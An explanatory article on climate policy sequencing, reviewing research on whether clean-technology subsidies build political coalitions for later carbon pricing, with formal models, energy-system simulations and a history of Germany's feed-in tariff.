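# Policy sequencing: how support for clean technology can build coalitions for later climate regulation

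## The claim that subsidies can prepare the way for regulation

Policy sequencing means adopting policies in an order that makes later, stricter ones politically or economically possible. In climate policy, the term usually means that a government first pays firms to build clean technology and then makes pollution costly. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the 2010s, partly to explain why so few governments had followed the standard economic advice to begin with a carbon price.

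A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. A government can set the charge itself, as a tax, or it can run an emissions trading system (ETS), also known as cap and trade. In an ETS, the government caps total emissions, divides the cap into permits and lets firms buy and sell them, and the price of a permit becomes the price of carbon. Economists like both versions because every emitter faces the same charge, so the cuts happen wherever they cost least. Governments have been slower to adopt them. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 13 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions were under a carbon price in 2016, and that the prices were generally low.

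The usual explanation for why carbon prices are hard to pass is that they impose immediate, visible costs on power companies and heavy manufacturers, which can calculate their losses and already employ lobbyists. The benefits go to people all over the world and to future generations, none of whom gains enough from one country's policy to make organising worthwhile. The political scientist Jonas Meckling, with Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman, set out the best-known version of the sequencing argument in *Science* in 2015. In a passage that Grist quotes, they described a contest between "the powerful few" and "the weak many", and added that even the carbon prices that do pass accommodate polluters so much that they achieve little.

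Subsidies reverse the pattern, because a small number of firms gain a lot while taxpayers or electricity customers each lose a little. This literature often discusses two instruments, feed-in tariffs and renewable quotas. A feed-in tariff guarantees producers of renewable electricity a set price for each unit they supply to the grid, usually for many years. A renewable quota (called a renewable portfolio standard in the US) requires electricity suppliers to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. A quota is not strictly a subsidy, since the government pays nobody, but it guarantees wind and solar firms a market. Both are forms of green industrial policy, which includes subsidies, guaranteed markets and other support meant to build clean-technology industries.

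### How a policy changes later politics

The theory behind the argument comes mostly from the study of pensions, unions and farm support. It concerns policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the known cases by two mechanisms: the resources and incentives a policy gives people, and the lessons they draw from it.

The resources and incentives a policy provides can create an interest group where none existed. Once Congress had made pensions for veterans of the American Civil War more generous, the veterans organised and demanded better ones. Swedish law let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join, and union membership rose. Policies can also lead ordinary citizens to make commitments that are hard to undo, which Pierson calls lock-in. American Social Security pays today's pensioners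 out of today's contributions, so a switch to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Ronald Reagan could not overcome this obstacle, but Margaret Thatcher, who inherited a much less mature scheme, moved Britain a long way towards private pensions.

The lessons that officials and voters draw from a policy are harder to trace. Officials tend to copy designs that seem to have worked before. In an account Pierson takes from the political scientist Douglas Arnold, voters respond to a policy only if they notice an effect and can connect it to a politician's decision. A new petrol tax easily meets both conditions, but a surcharge on electricity bills to pay for a feed-in tariff may meet neither, at least while it is small.

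Feedback can also be negative, weakening a policy or its successors. American regulations of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, and executives who had previously lobbied sector by sector discovered a common interest. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of large companies, grew out of that reaction. Civil War pensions created a powerful lobby to defend them, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of political patronage, and the memory held back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s. This precedent complicates the claim that subsidies prepare the way for more ambitious policy.

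A subsidy's political effect also depends heavily on whom it organises. Pierson describes how Swedish farm supports in the 1930s drew small farmers into an alliance with urban workers. American farm supports mobilised affluent growers, whose organisation often worked with conservatives against urban liberals. Both governments created a constituency, a group that gains from a policy and may act to defend or extend it, but only the Swedish one became an ally for further reform. Pierson acknowledges that such examples illustrate what can happen without showing how often it does.

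### From carrots to sticks

Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman applied this reasoning to energy. They start with a country where no strong interest group wants climate policy and several strong ones fear it. The government therefore begins by supporting particular clean industries. Biber (2024), in Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, explains that the support has to be targeted because money spread thinly over the whole economy is unlikely to bring about investments large enough to change what any industry lobbies for, and a carbon price high enough to do so would not pass. Targeted money draws firms and investors into long-lived clean assets. They then lobby for climate policy because it protects those assets and raises their value. With an industry's support, the government can more easily put a price on carbon, or as the four authors wrote, "Carrots buy sticks." Kelsey uses the term "green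 spiral" for the repeating version, in which policy enlarges the industry and the industry then supports more ambitious policy.

Biber also describes a process that does not depend on lobbying. Subsidised deployment makes clean technology cheaper, which makes a given cut in emissions easier to require. This is the cost effect of sequencing. The interest-group effect is different: early support creates groups that lobby, campaign or vote for later regulation. The two are easy to confuse because one subsidy produces both at about the same time, and researchers have since tried to separate them statistically.

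Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, calculates that consumption contributed 55.5 percent of economic growth in the United States between 2009 and 2019, against about 3 percent in Germany. American consumption is also unusually carbon-intensive, with more cars, more driving and cheaper petrol than in other rich democracies. An early carbon price there would hit the main source of growth, and Driscoll thinks this helps to explain why senators of both parties resisted the cap-and-trade bill of 2009. Subsidies for clean transport and electricity would give households alternatives before a carbon price takes effect.

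The main evidence in the 2015 article was that about two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted some form of carbon pricing by 2013 already had a feed-in tariff, a renewable quota or both (Hulac 2015, *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*). Kelsey also pointed to the failure of cap-and-trade plans in Australia and the US Congress, neither of which had first adopted renewable policies as strong as those of California, Denmark or Germany.

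This evidence is weaker than it looks because the count includes only places that priced carbon. It leaves out places that supported renewables for years but never priced carbon, so it can't show whether early support made carbon pricing more likely. A common cause could also produce the same order. A country with many environmentally minded voters will probably want both policies and adopt the easier one first. The two failures help the argument a little, but Australia and the United States differ from Denmark in many ways besides their renewable policies.

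Economists had a different objection, that subsidies pay more than necessary for each tonne of carbon. Kelsey replied in the University of California, Berkeley's *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015) that less efficient but politically stronger tools may lower the total cost in the long run if they speed up the whole process. That is possible, but it depends on governments adopting the later, cheaper policies. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner accepted that the sequence had worked politically in California and the European Union, but identified two risks. Firms can collect more than it would have taken to get them to invest (excess rent capture), and early choices of technology or policy can become hard to leave even when better ones exist (harmful lock-in). Biber adds that the cost of subsidies grows with the industry and that the money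 can go to richer people. Early electric cars are expensive, so richer buyers collect most of the subsidy while taxpayers in general fund it.

Lock-in creates a difficulty for the argument. Early support has to be hard to repeal, or the new industry will not survive long enough to help pass later regulation. But cheaper and broader policies eventually have to replace that support, and the firms that made it hard to repeal may resist the change.

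### Four barriers and a test

Pahle and his colleagues, who included Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman, turned the argument into a more general framework. It concerns stringency, or how much a policy demands. They judge stringency by the policy's main settings, such as the carbon price or the volume of subsidies, and by the resulting emissions cuts. They call a series of reforms "ratcheting up" if each stage helps make a stricter one possible, and "ratcheting out" if the next stage covers more sectors or places. They describe four kinds of barrier to such reforms and match each with earlier policies that might relax it.

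| Barrier | Why it limits stringency | Earlier policies that may relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Deeper cuts need dearer technology, and clumsy rules add to the bill | Technology support that brings prices down, with an end date; then more market-based rules covering more sectors |
| Distribution of gains and losses | Organised losers can block a policy that has no organised winners | Green industrial policy that creates winners; exemptions or free permits for the losers |
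| Institutions | Agencies lack expertise, governments favour the short term, and some decisions need many consents | Use of existing agencies; long-term bodies and laws that resist repeal; first steps that need fewer consents; public hearings |
| Free riding | One country pays while others benefit, and polluting firms may move abroad | International agreements and linked carbon markets; payments to reluctant partners; the spread of cheap clean technology |

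In this framework, policy can be only as strict as the tightest barrier allows. Relaxing that barrier lets stringency rise until it reaches the next one. A subsidy can therefore achieve its own goal without making stricter policy possible. For example, cheaper solar panels would not have given the European Union a carbon tax, because EU tax measures need the consent of every member state. Pahle and colleagues cite this requirement as a decisive reason why the EU chose an emissions trading system (ETS) instead.

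Remedies can also interfere with one another. A carbon price is the standard remedy for high cost, but it may drive industry abroad if other countries have no such price, and it may erode support for all climate policy where voters distrust the government. Subsidies, by contrast, help with the distributional barrier by creating winners, but they make the cost barrier worse if nobody can later withdraw them. Political scientists in this field tend to worry about the lack of a coalition and economists about the rising cost, and the paper does not resolve that disagreement.

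The paper gives a three-part test for recognising a real sequence. An analyst has to show that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a consequence. The test is meant to rule out cases in which one event merely happened after another. By this standard, the count of 54 jurisdictions establishes only an order of events. Pahle and colleagues concede that the causal links are very hard to prove, and they present their own cases, Germany and California, as a source of hypotheses.

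Under the framework's test, a sequence counts whether or not politicians planned it or even noticed it. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a post announcing the journal version of the paper, describes sequencing more narrowly, as a deliberate approach in which the barriers to future policy guide present choices. The broader definition is sensible for historians. It is less reassuring for a government that wants to use sequencing as a strategy, because sequences that happened by accident don't show that a government can produce one on purpose.

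### Subsidies that survive, grow or lead to regulation

The test has a gap, because a country could pass all three parts by subsidising wind farms and then subsidising more of them, without any polluter facing a new cost. Pahle and colleagues count the volume of subsidies as a measure of stringency, and their clearest example of ratcheting up is the rise in renewable electricity targets in Germany and California. Accounts of sequencing often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence.

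The most modest version of the claim is that subsidies create support for their own continuation. Firms that depend on a programme fight its repeal, as Civil War veterans would have fought the repeal of their pensions. Grist makes the same point about renewable quotas that an industry already benefits from. Evidence for this claim would be repeal attempts that beneficiaries helped to defeat.

A somewhat stronger claim is that subsidies lead to more subsidies. The coalition for spending can grow very wide, because almost any industry will accept public money. *The Decarbonization Bargain*, a study of climate politics as a conflict over who gains and who loses, finds that a growing number of carbon-intensive industries have joined green groups in demanding more public spending on the transition. These industries could decarbonise with help. Their support is useful to a government, but it is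 not evidence that they would accept a charge on their remaining emissions.

The full claim is that subsidies lead to regulation because the groups and cheaper technologies they create make it possible to impose costs on polluters. This does not follow from the weaker claims, and can even conflict with them. For example, a carbon price raises the market price of electricity, which normally benefits companies that sell clean power, but a solar company with a feed-in tariff receives a guaranteed price regardless of the market. If the government proposes to replace the tariff with a carbon price, the company has good reason to object. Pahle and colleagues report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that the renewable coalition in Germany has opposed such a replacement. They see a similar risk in North America, where new gas-fired power stations helped to cut emissions but could create a constituency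 against further cuts.

A coalition that wants regulation still has to overcome opposition from established industries. In *The political logics of clean energy transitions*, Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) point out that early subsidies pass partly because they impose no direct costs on those industries. Success in passing subsidies is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when the industries stand to lose. Resistance grows as clean technology takes more of the market, and public support for the subsidies can fade as their cost becomes visible. Breetz and colleagues conclude that the conditions that create new winners do not always allow incumbents to lose. In *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, an interview-based study of Colorado, Illinois and New York, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling likewise attribute strong policy to both a mobilised coalition in favour and a divided fossil-fuel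 opposition. Subsidies contribute most obviously to mobilising the coalition.

Recent modelling suggests that subsidies alone cannot decarbonize the American energy system. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2025) simulates that system and finds that a strategy which begins with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size later. *What About Emissions?*, an essay on the results by Peng, one of the researchers, reports that subsidies in the model cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030. Oil and gas use stays high in many parts of the system, however, because cheaper clean energy does not by itself close fossil fuel facilities. If the government switches to a carbon price within ten years, the price it needs in 2050 is only 11 percent higher than if it had used a carbon price from the start, for the same cumulative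 emissions on a path to an 80 percent cut. After twenty years of subsidies alone, the gap can reach 40 percent. The model covers technology costs and deployment and assumes that the carbon price arrives on schedule, so it does not test whether ten years of subsidies would make a legislature more willing to pass one.

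## Models of how a subsidy today changes the policy possible later

Other researchers have modelled the political decision itself. An invented example, with made-up numbers, helps to show what an early subsidy would have to change. Suppose that a legislature passes a carbon price if

M = B + G − F − H

is at least zero. B is general public support for the carbon price, G is what the clean industry would gain from it, F is what the fossil industry would lose, and H is the cost to households, all in the same arbitrary units of political weight.

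| Situation | B | G | F | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier subsidy | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Subsidy only makes clean technology cheaper | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| Subsidy only creates a clean industry | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Subsidy does both | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Subsidy does both, but the industry moves abroad | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| Subsidy does both, but adds a surcharge of 3 to household bills | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −3 |

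The cost effect lowers H and the interest-group effect raises G. The carbon price needs both effects to pass, and together they are just enough. If the factories then move abroad, households keep the cheap equipment but the local industry has little left to gain, and the carbon price fails. It also fails if electricity customers fund the subsidy through a surcharge larger than their savings from cheaper technology.

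In this imaginary country, the carbon price needed both falling costs and the new industry, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. The example assumes that the fossil industry's loss never changes, that nobody plans ahead, and that it does not matter who governs. The formal models relax these assumptions, and some reach conclusions that the example would not suggest.

### Governments that expect to lose office

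A government that supports renewable energy also changes the politics its successor will face. *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2013) analyses how governments use this effect. In its model, "green" and "brown" governments differ in how much they want renewable energy. The government in office decides how much public support to give. That support strengthens the coalition in favour of renewables, and the next government must then set its own policy with that stronger coalition in place. World energy prices also rise and fall for reasons outside either side's control.

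A green government subsidises renewables both because it wants the energy and because a large renewables constituency would make it harder for a brown successor to reverse course. A brown government may also see some use for renewables, for example as protection against expensive imported fuel, but it supports them less than their merits would justify because it does not want to create that constituency. Strong political competition strengthens this motive. A brown government that is sure of staying in office can run a modest programme at little political risk, while one that may soon lose to a green party would be creating a constituency that helps its rival.

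The constituency has less effect on policy when international energy prices are high, presumably because expensive oil and gas give any government a reason to support alternatives. Aklin and Urpelainen also tested the argument on data and found that political competition affected how governments responded to energy shocks, and that governments exploited these feedbacks for political gain.

This makes the historical record harder to interpret. If brown governments withhold subsidies because they expect regulation to follow, early subsidies will be most common where green parties governed, and those parties probably wanted regulation anyway. The model also implies that when advocates of sequencing announce that subsidies are the first step towards a carbon price, they give their opponents a reason to block the subsidies.

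A policy can create the constituency that supports it. *How do electoral competition and special interests shape the stringency of renewable energy standards?* models a green politician who designs a standard that creates profits for the renewables industry, and so gains the industry's support at elections. This makes her more likely to win, and so makes the standard more likely to take effect, even if the industry was disorganised when she designed the policy.

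*Political Competition And Renewable Energy Transitions Over Long Time Horizons* (Dumas, Rising and Urpelainen, 2016) extends this kind of analysis over decades. In its model, the parties' policies affect their chances of election, and technology costs come from real renewable energy data. The Santa Fe Institute, where Dumas was a fellow, reports that winning an early election changed the fifty-year path much more than winning a later one. One would expect this if technological progress and political support both accumulate.

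Party ideology mattered most when the two parties disagreed about how important energy policy was. The party that cared less then moved towards the position of the one that cared more, while the more committed party tried to please the electorate. This could in principle work against clean energy, if a strongly committed brown party drew a less committed green party towards its position. Dumas thought the United States was still far from having a green party that led the other party and had a committed electorate behind it.

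### Plants that keep running under the next government

A subsidy can also reduce emissions under a later government hostile to climate policy, even if it creates no constituency for that policy. Clean plants that companies have already built keep running and displace pollution whoever governs next. *Sticks vs Carrots* (Behmer 2023) shows when this committed-capital effect justifies a subsidy.

The model has an electricity market with clean and fossil power, and two political parties but no lobbies. Fossil power needs fuel, while clean power needs only equipment, so once a company has built a wind farm, each further unit of electricity costs nothing to produce. Nobody can recover the money spent on a wind farm by dismantling it. The parties differ only in the cost they assign to the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is higher for the green party than for the brown party. The probability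 that one party replaces the other in office is fixed, so neither can improve its chances through its energy policy.

If the green party governed forever, its best policy would be a carbon tax equal to its estimate of the damage from emissions. Companies would expect fossil power to stay expensive and so build the right amount of clean capacity. Adding a subsidy would lead them to build too much. This is the standard economic advice. In a 2017 poll of prominent economists that Behmer cites, 60 percent thought carbon taxes more efficient than subsidies and 18 percent thought the opposite. None of them mentioned changes of government in their written comments.

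Now suppose that the green party may lose the next election. Companies expect that a brown government would lower the carbon tax and electricity prices would fall, so they build less today, even though today's tax is as high as before. The green party could raise the tax above its estimate of the damage from emissions, but that would cut current fossil generation by more than the party thinks worthwhile. A subsidy for construction restores the investment without this side effect. The best policy is therefore a carbon tax and a subsidy together, even though the green party can set the tax at any level.

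In the basic model, a green party that might lose office wants the same number of wind farms as one that is sure to stay in power. The risk of losing gives an extra wind farm the added benefit of displacing pollution under a brown government, but it also makes the farm's electricity worth less, because fossil power would be cheap in those years. These two effects cancel out exactly. The party needs the subsidy only because companies would otherwise build too little.

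Its size comes from comparing how a company and the green party value one more dollar of clean plant. Both count the expected revenue from selling the electricity, under either government. The green party also counts the pollution that the plant will displace under a brown government, insofar as the brown party's low tax does not already charge for the damage. The company ignores this benefit, so the subsidy has to equal it. As a share of the investment cost, the subsidy is

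s = β × θ × (D − d) × e ÷ c

Here θ is the probability that the green party loses office, and D and d are the values that the green and brown parties put on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. One more megawatt-hour of clean electricity displaces e tonnes of pollution and costs c to produce. The discount factor β accounts for the benefits starting only after the election.

The subsidy is zero if the parties agree about the damage, because D − d is then zero. It is also zero if investment is fully reversible, because a brown government could undo what its predecessor built, making e zero. The subsidy therefore depends on polarisation and irreversibility, along with some risk of losing power. The formula excludes pollution displaced under future green governments because their carbon tax already charges for it in full.

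Behmer uses American figures for most of the inputs. The discount factor is 0.81 for a four-year term, and the chance of losing office is one half. The green party values a tonne of carbon dioxide at $51, as the Obama and Biden administrations did, and the brown party at $1, as the first Trump administration did. Clean electricity costs $64 per megawatt-hour. Estimates of the pollution it displaces range from 0.17 to 0.59 tonnes per megawatt-hour and come from Abrell, Kosch and Rausch, who studied hourly changes in wind and sunshine in Germany and Spain in 2014 and 2015.

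With the lower estimate, the formula gives 0.81 × 0.5 × 50 × 0.17 ÷ 64, or about 5 percent of the investment cost. Behmer reports a range of 5 to 17 percent, though the rounded inputs give nearly 19 percent at the upper end. A second method, which simulates the whole electricity market, gives 5 to 13 percent. The upper end is lower because each additional unit of clean power costs more as subsidies expand the industry.

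These estimates depend heavily on what the green party believes about climate damage. If it puts the damage at $191 a tonne, a figure the Biden administration was considering, the formula gives between 20 and 66 percent. Behmer treats the results only as suggestive. The European data also capture how power stations respond within hours, which may be a poor guide to which plants Americans will build or close over decades.

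In Behmer's main estimate, clean investment would be 34 percent lower with a carbon tax alone than with the optimal subsidy. The gap is 29 percent for a middle value of the pollution displaced. Companies in the model anticipate future policy, so a carbon tax they expect to be temporary affects what they build much less than a permanent one.

When elections recur indefinitely in Behmer's model, the brown party also subsidises clean plants, at about 60 percent of the green party's rate. It wants a few wind farms for its own reasons, and companies would otherwise wait for the generous subsidies they expect from the next green government. Behmer warns that this result may not hold if the model changes slightly, for example if new plants take time to start producing. In Aklin and Urpelainen's model, by contrast, brown governments hold back support to avoid creating a constituency for clean energy.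 The brown party in Behmer's model has no such reason to hold back, because wind farms there have no political influence.

The committed-capital effect is strongest for technologies that are expensive to build and cheap to run. Equipment accounts for 73 percent of the lifetime cost of new wind power and 79 percent for solar, so an owner has good reason to keep selling electricity even at a low price. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide from a factory's exhaust, by contrast, costs money to run every day, so the owner would probably switch it off if a new government abolished the carbon price that made it worthwhile. Plants also wear out, usually after 25 to 50 years, and Behmer's model does not account for this.

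The effect also differs from policy sequencing in the strict sense, because the brown party sets the same low carbon tax with or without the subsidy. Emissions fall because the wind farms are already there. In the invented example, the subsidy would still reduce emissions even if M stayed at −5 forever.

### When the successor chooses a stricter policy

Fuest and Meier (2022), in *Sustainable Finance and Climate Change*, also assume that investment is irreversible, but in their model the subsidy changes what the next government wants. The economy has a clean sector and a carbon-intensive one, and the government limits emissions with a cap. A green government first sets a subsidy for clean capital, and investors then commit their money. An election follows, which the green party wins with a fixed probability. The winner sets the cap, and workers then move between the two sectors until wages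 are equal.

The subsidy leaves the clean sector with more equipment, which draws workers away from the carbon-intensive sector. With fewer workers and less capital there, an extra tonne of permitted emissions adds less to national income. Tightening the cap therefore costs less, and even a conservative government chooses a stricter cap than it would have without the subsidy. In the invented example, this would lower F, the fossil industry's loss, which the cost and interest-group effects did not change. This mechanism also works without a lobby, but unlike Behmer's, it leads from a subsidy to stricter regulation.

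The subsidy lowers national income because it moves capital to where it produces less. A green government accepts this loss to influence a successor that cares less about emissions. Fuest and Meier prove that a small subsidy is worthwhile for such a government, but this does not imply that a large one would be.

Their result also depends on investors being unable to move their capital after the government sets the cap. If investors could move it, a small subsidy would probably still tighten the cap, but a large one could loosen it, because it would make the country poorer and so less willing to give up income for the climate. A looser cap would also draw capital back out of the clean sector, which the subsidy had made inefficiently large.

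Fuest and Meier also identify a problem involving trade. With a fixed national cap, the subsidy shrinks carbon-intensive production at home, so the country imports more of those goods. If foreign producers face no cap, world emissions rise. Kotchen and Maggi (2025), in *Carbon Taxes and Green Subsidies in a World Economy*, find instead that green subsidies lower emissions both at home and abroad. The results probably differ partly because Fuest and Meier model a country too small to affect world prices. Kotchen and Maggi also find a reason for sequencing other than building coalitions. In their model, an international climate agreement eventually removes green subsidies, but if countries can change policy only gradually, the agreement may begin by increasing them.

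Locked-in investment can also work against later regulation. Hagen and Kollenbach (2025), in *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections*, model a party of the young and a party of the old. The young invest in fossil and renewable capacity and depend on the income from it when they are old. A high carbon tax in the next period could leave some of their fossil plants idle. If the party of the young expects to lose office, it can set a high subsidy for renewables now, which changes the mix of plants enough that its successor will not choose a high carbon tax. The subsidy binds the next government, as it does in Fuest and Meier's model, but here it protects the owners of fossil plants.

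The difference comes partly from the parties' goals. In Fuest and Meier's model, parties weigh national income against emissions, while in Hagen and Kollenbach's they serve their own voters, who own the power stations. A subsidy's effect on later policy therefore depends on who receives it and what else they own.

### The cost of waiting

In all these models, the subsidy can affect later policy or the plants that a later government inherits. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* models what happens if the sequence goes ahead as planned. According to Clark's *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, the study used GCAM-USA, a model of the energy system in all 50 states. GCAM-USA advances in five-year steps and finds the prices that balance supply and demand at each step. Decisions in the model are based on current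 conditions, not expected future ones, so the carbon price has no effect before it begins. In Behmer's model, by contrast, companies base their investments on what they expect the next government to do.

*Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026) gives the dates for each scenario, and Peng's earlier essay gives the carbon prices. Each scenario is compared with one that uses only a carbon price and has the same cumulative emissions.

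| Scenario | Subsidies | Carbon price | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price alone | None | 2025 to 2050 | Baseline |
| Early switch | 2020 to 2030 | 2035 to 2050 | 11% higher |
| Late switch | 2020 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | Up to 40% higher |
| Interrupted subsidies and late switch | 2020, then 2030 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | 67% higher |

The 11 percent increase is for an 80 percent cut in emissions, and it is smaller under weaker targets. If the country switches late, the carbon price applies only in the last two steps of the model, 2045 and 2050, and has to make up for two decades without one. The country also relies much more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which few companies have done on a large scale. Faster innovation would lower the carbon price needed in the scenarios that begin with subsidies.

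The last scenario is the same as the late switch, except that the subsidies disappear for one five-year step, in 2025. This gap reduces the emissions cut achieved by 2030 from 32 percent to 24 percent, and later policy has to make up the difference. Congress partially repealed American clean-energy subsidies in 2025, so the scenario is more than hypothetical. Peng doubts that a government would impose a carbon price 67 percent higher, and thinks it would more likely settle for a weaker target.

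In the study's main scenarios, subsidies alone did not achieve deep decarbonisation by mid-century. Some accounts of the study make them sound more effective than this. Clark, for example, writes that consistent incentives can bring an 80 percent cut in energy-related emissions by then.

A higher carbon price is also harder to pass. In the earlier invented country, subsidies had just brought M up to zero, with F at 6 and H at 2. If both losses rise in proportion to the carbon price, an 11 percent increase in the price lowers M to about −0.9, and a 40 percent increase lowers it to −3.2. If the clean industry's gain rises in the same proportion, these shortfalls are half as large, but the carbon price still fails. Waiting therefore helps only if support grows faster than the eventual carbon price. These numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast. A real legislature would also probably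 vote on a low initial price that rises over time.

The energy model takes the arrival of the carbon price as given, so it estimates the cost of delay without testing whether a coalition forms. Suppose a carbon price has a one-in-ten chance of passing today. Many governments would accept an 11 percent higher price in 2050 if ten years of subsidies raised that chance to one in two, but they would gain nothing by waiting if the chance stayed the same.

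Peng calls bringing policy choices inside such models the "next frontier". Subsidies would then affect both innovation and the growth of a green coalition, and these would determine whether penalties followed. To build that model, researchers would need to know how much a subsidy strengthens the coalition and how much a stronger coalition changes the law.

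## Germany's feed-in tariff and the industry it created

When Germany passed its first feed-in law in 1990, it had about 20 megawatts of wind turbines and 1.5 megawatts of solar panels, an industry too small to have forced the law through. Lauber and Mez (2004), in *Three Decades of Renewable Electricity Policies in Germany*, give more importance to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The German public had been evenly split over nuclear power before the accident, but within two years more than 70 percent opposed it. Climate change became a national issue at about the same time, and a parliamentary commission proposed a feed-in law among other measures.

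Two conservative backbenchers had already suggested a tariff for wind power in 1988, and the government had placated them with smaller programmes for wind turbines and solar roofs. The idea soon returned, with support from every party in parliament. Jacobsson and Lauber (2006), in *The politics and policy of energy system transformation*, add that an association of some 3,500 small hydropower owners, many of them politically conservative, helped to win over other small businesses. The big utilities hardly resisted, because they expected the law to help only a few hundred megawatts of hydropower and were busy taking over the East German electricity industry.

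The law obliged each utility to connect renewable plants in its area and to buy their electricity at a set share of the average retail price. For wind and solar the share was 90 percent, or about 17 pfennigs (just under 9 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour. This rate made wind farms profitable, especially with other subsidies, but it was far below the cost of solar power. The local utility bore most of the extra cost, so the burden was heaviest for utilities on the windy coast.

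### The fight to keep the tariff

By 1995 Germany had more than 1,100 megawatts of wind power, and the utilities had begun to take the law seriously. They had already seen the subsidy for burning expensive German coal grow from €0.4 billion in 1975 to more than €4 billion a year by the early 1990s. In 1996 the utilities' association complained to the European Commission that the feed-in tariff was illegal state aid. The Commission suggested several changes, including a cut in the wind rate from 90 to 75 percent of the retail price. The German economics ministry, the utilities' main ally in government, then asked parliament to cut the rate.

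In 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmental, wind and solar associations in a large demonstration against the proposed cut. The proposal lost in committee by eight votes to seven. One turbine executive, a member of the governing Christian Democrats (CDU), said, "In this matter we collaborate with both the Greens and the Communists."

| Group | Interest in the tariff | Role |
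|---|---|---|
| Small hydropower owners (about 3,500) | Sold electricity at the tariff | Campaigned for the 1990 law |
| Wind and solar associations | Represented manufacturers and plant owners | Joined the 1997 demonstration and lobbied for better rates |
| Farmers' groups | Some farmers owned turbines | Joined the 1997 demonstration |
| VDMA, the machinery makers' association (about 3,000 firms) | Some members made turbines or parts | Backed the tariff in 1997 and its successor in 2000 |
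| IG Metall, the metalworkers' union | Manufacturing jobs | Joined the 1997 demonstration and backed the 2000 law |
| Church groups | No obvious commercial interest | Joined the 1997 demonstration |
| Service workers' union ver.di and the small-business confederation BVMW | Mostly indirect | Joined the coalition in 2003 |

VDMA's member firms had about a million employees, but most did work unrelated to wind turbines. Jacobsson and Lauber estimated that Germany had 120,000 to 150,000 renewable energy jobs in total in the early 2000s. The machinery makers mattered because they were a respected part of German industry and could contradict the main industry federation, the BDI, which opposed the later and more generous law of 2000.

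This episode supports the most modest version of the sequencing argument, that a subsidy creates people who will defend it. It does not show that the turbine makers were decisive, because the margin was one vote and any of several groups could have supplied it. The German public was also already sympathetic. In a 1993 survey of 24 countries, concern about global warming was highest in Germany. Jacobsson and Lauber also report that as many as 20 Christian Democrats were prepared to vote against the cut in the full chamber, but their source, Hermann Scheer, was not a neutral observer. He was a Social Democratic (SPD) legislator who led the solar association Eurosolar.

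The attack on the rates failed, but the market for wind turbines stagnated from 1996 to 1998 while investors waited to see whether the rates would survive. Once they knew the rates would stay, larger firms began making turbines and financing wind farms, which strengthened the coalition again.

### Twenty-year guarantees

Solar power had no comparable industry in the 1990s. Eurosolar proposed a programme for 100,000 solar roofs in 1993, and the SPD took up the idea a year later, but the conservative-liberal government refused. Local activists sustained the market by persuading several dozen cities to pay solar owners the full cost of their electricity. ASE, a leading manufacturer of solar cells, threatened to move abroad if the German market did not grow. After receiving a promise of a new federal programme, it built a 20-megawatt factory in Germany, which opened in 1998 and gave the company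 an interest in the programme before it had passed.

The SPD and the Greens won the 1998 election and began the 100,000-roof programme in January 1999. They then turned to the feed-in law, which set its rates as a percentage of retail electricity prices. Those prices fell when the government opened the electricity market to competition in 1998, and the rates fell with them. SPD legislators feared for the wind turbine industry, by then the second largest in the world. The economics ministry was again unhelpful, so the two parties' legislators wrote their own bill, with help from VDMA, IG Metall and the solar manufacturers.

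The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 gave each new plant a fixed rate, usually for 20 years. Solar owners received 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wind farms received 9.1 cents for at least five years and then, depending on how windy the site was, as little as 6.2 cents. The rate for new solar plants fell by about 5 percent a year to follow the expected fall in costs, but existing plants kept their original rate. The Act also spread the cost across the whole country and let the big utilities claim the tariff for their own plants, which gave some former opponents a reason to favor it.

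The tariff's 20-year price guarantee made it easier for people without much capital to borrow. According to a 2013 study by the consultancy trend:research and Leuphana University, citizens and farmers owned nearly half of Germany's renewable capacity in 2012, counting minority stakes. The tariff had therefore created a constituency of owners across the country as well as an industry, and those owners kept their stake after most German solar manufacturers collapsed.

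The coalition held up in its next test, in 2003, when the economics minister, Wolfgang Clement, a Social Democrat from Germany's main coal state, attacked the tariff and proposed competitive tenders instead. He won lower rates for onshore wind, but the tariff survived and solar rates rose. Conservative state governments, which had at first opposed the bill, voted for it after modest changes.

Targets for renewable electricity rose repeatedly over the next two decades.

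| Date | Target share of electricity | Parties in government |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.5% by 2010 | SPD and Greens |
| 2004 | 20% by 2020 | SPD and Greens |
| Late 2000s | 30% by 2020 | Conservatives and SPD |
| 2010–2011 | At least 80% by 2050 | Conservatives and liberals |
| By 2020 | 65% by 2030 | Conservatives and SPD |
| 2022, still in force in 2026 | 80% by 2030 | SPD, Greens and liberals |

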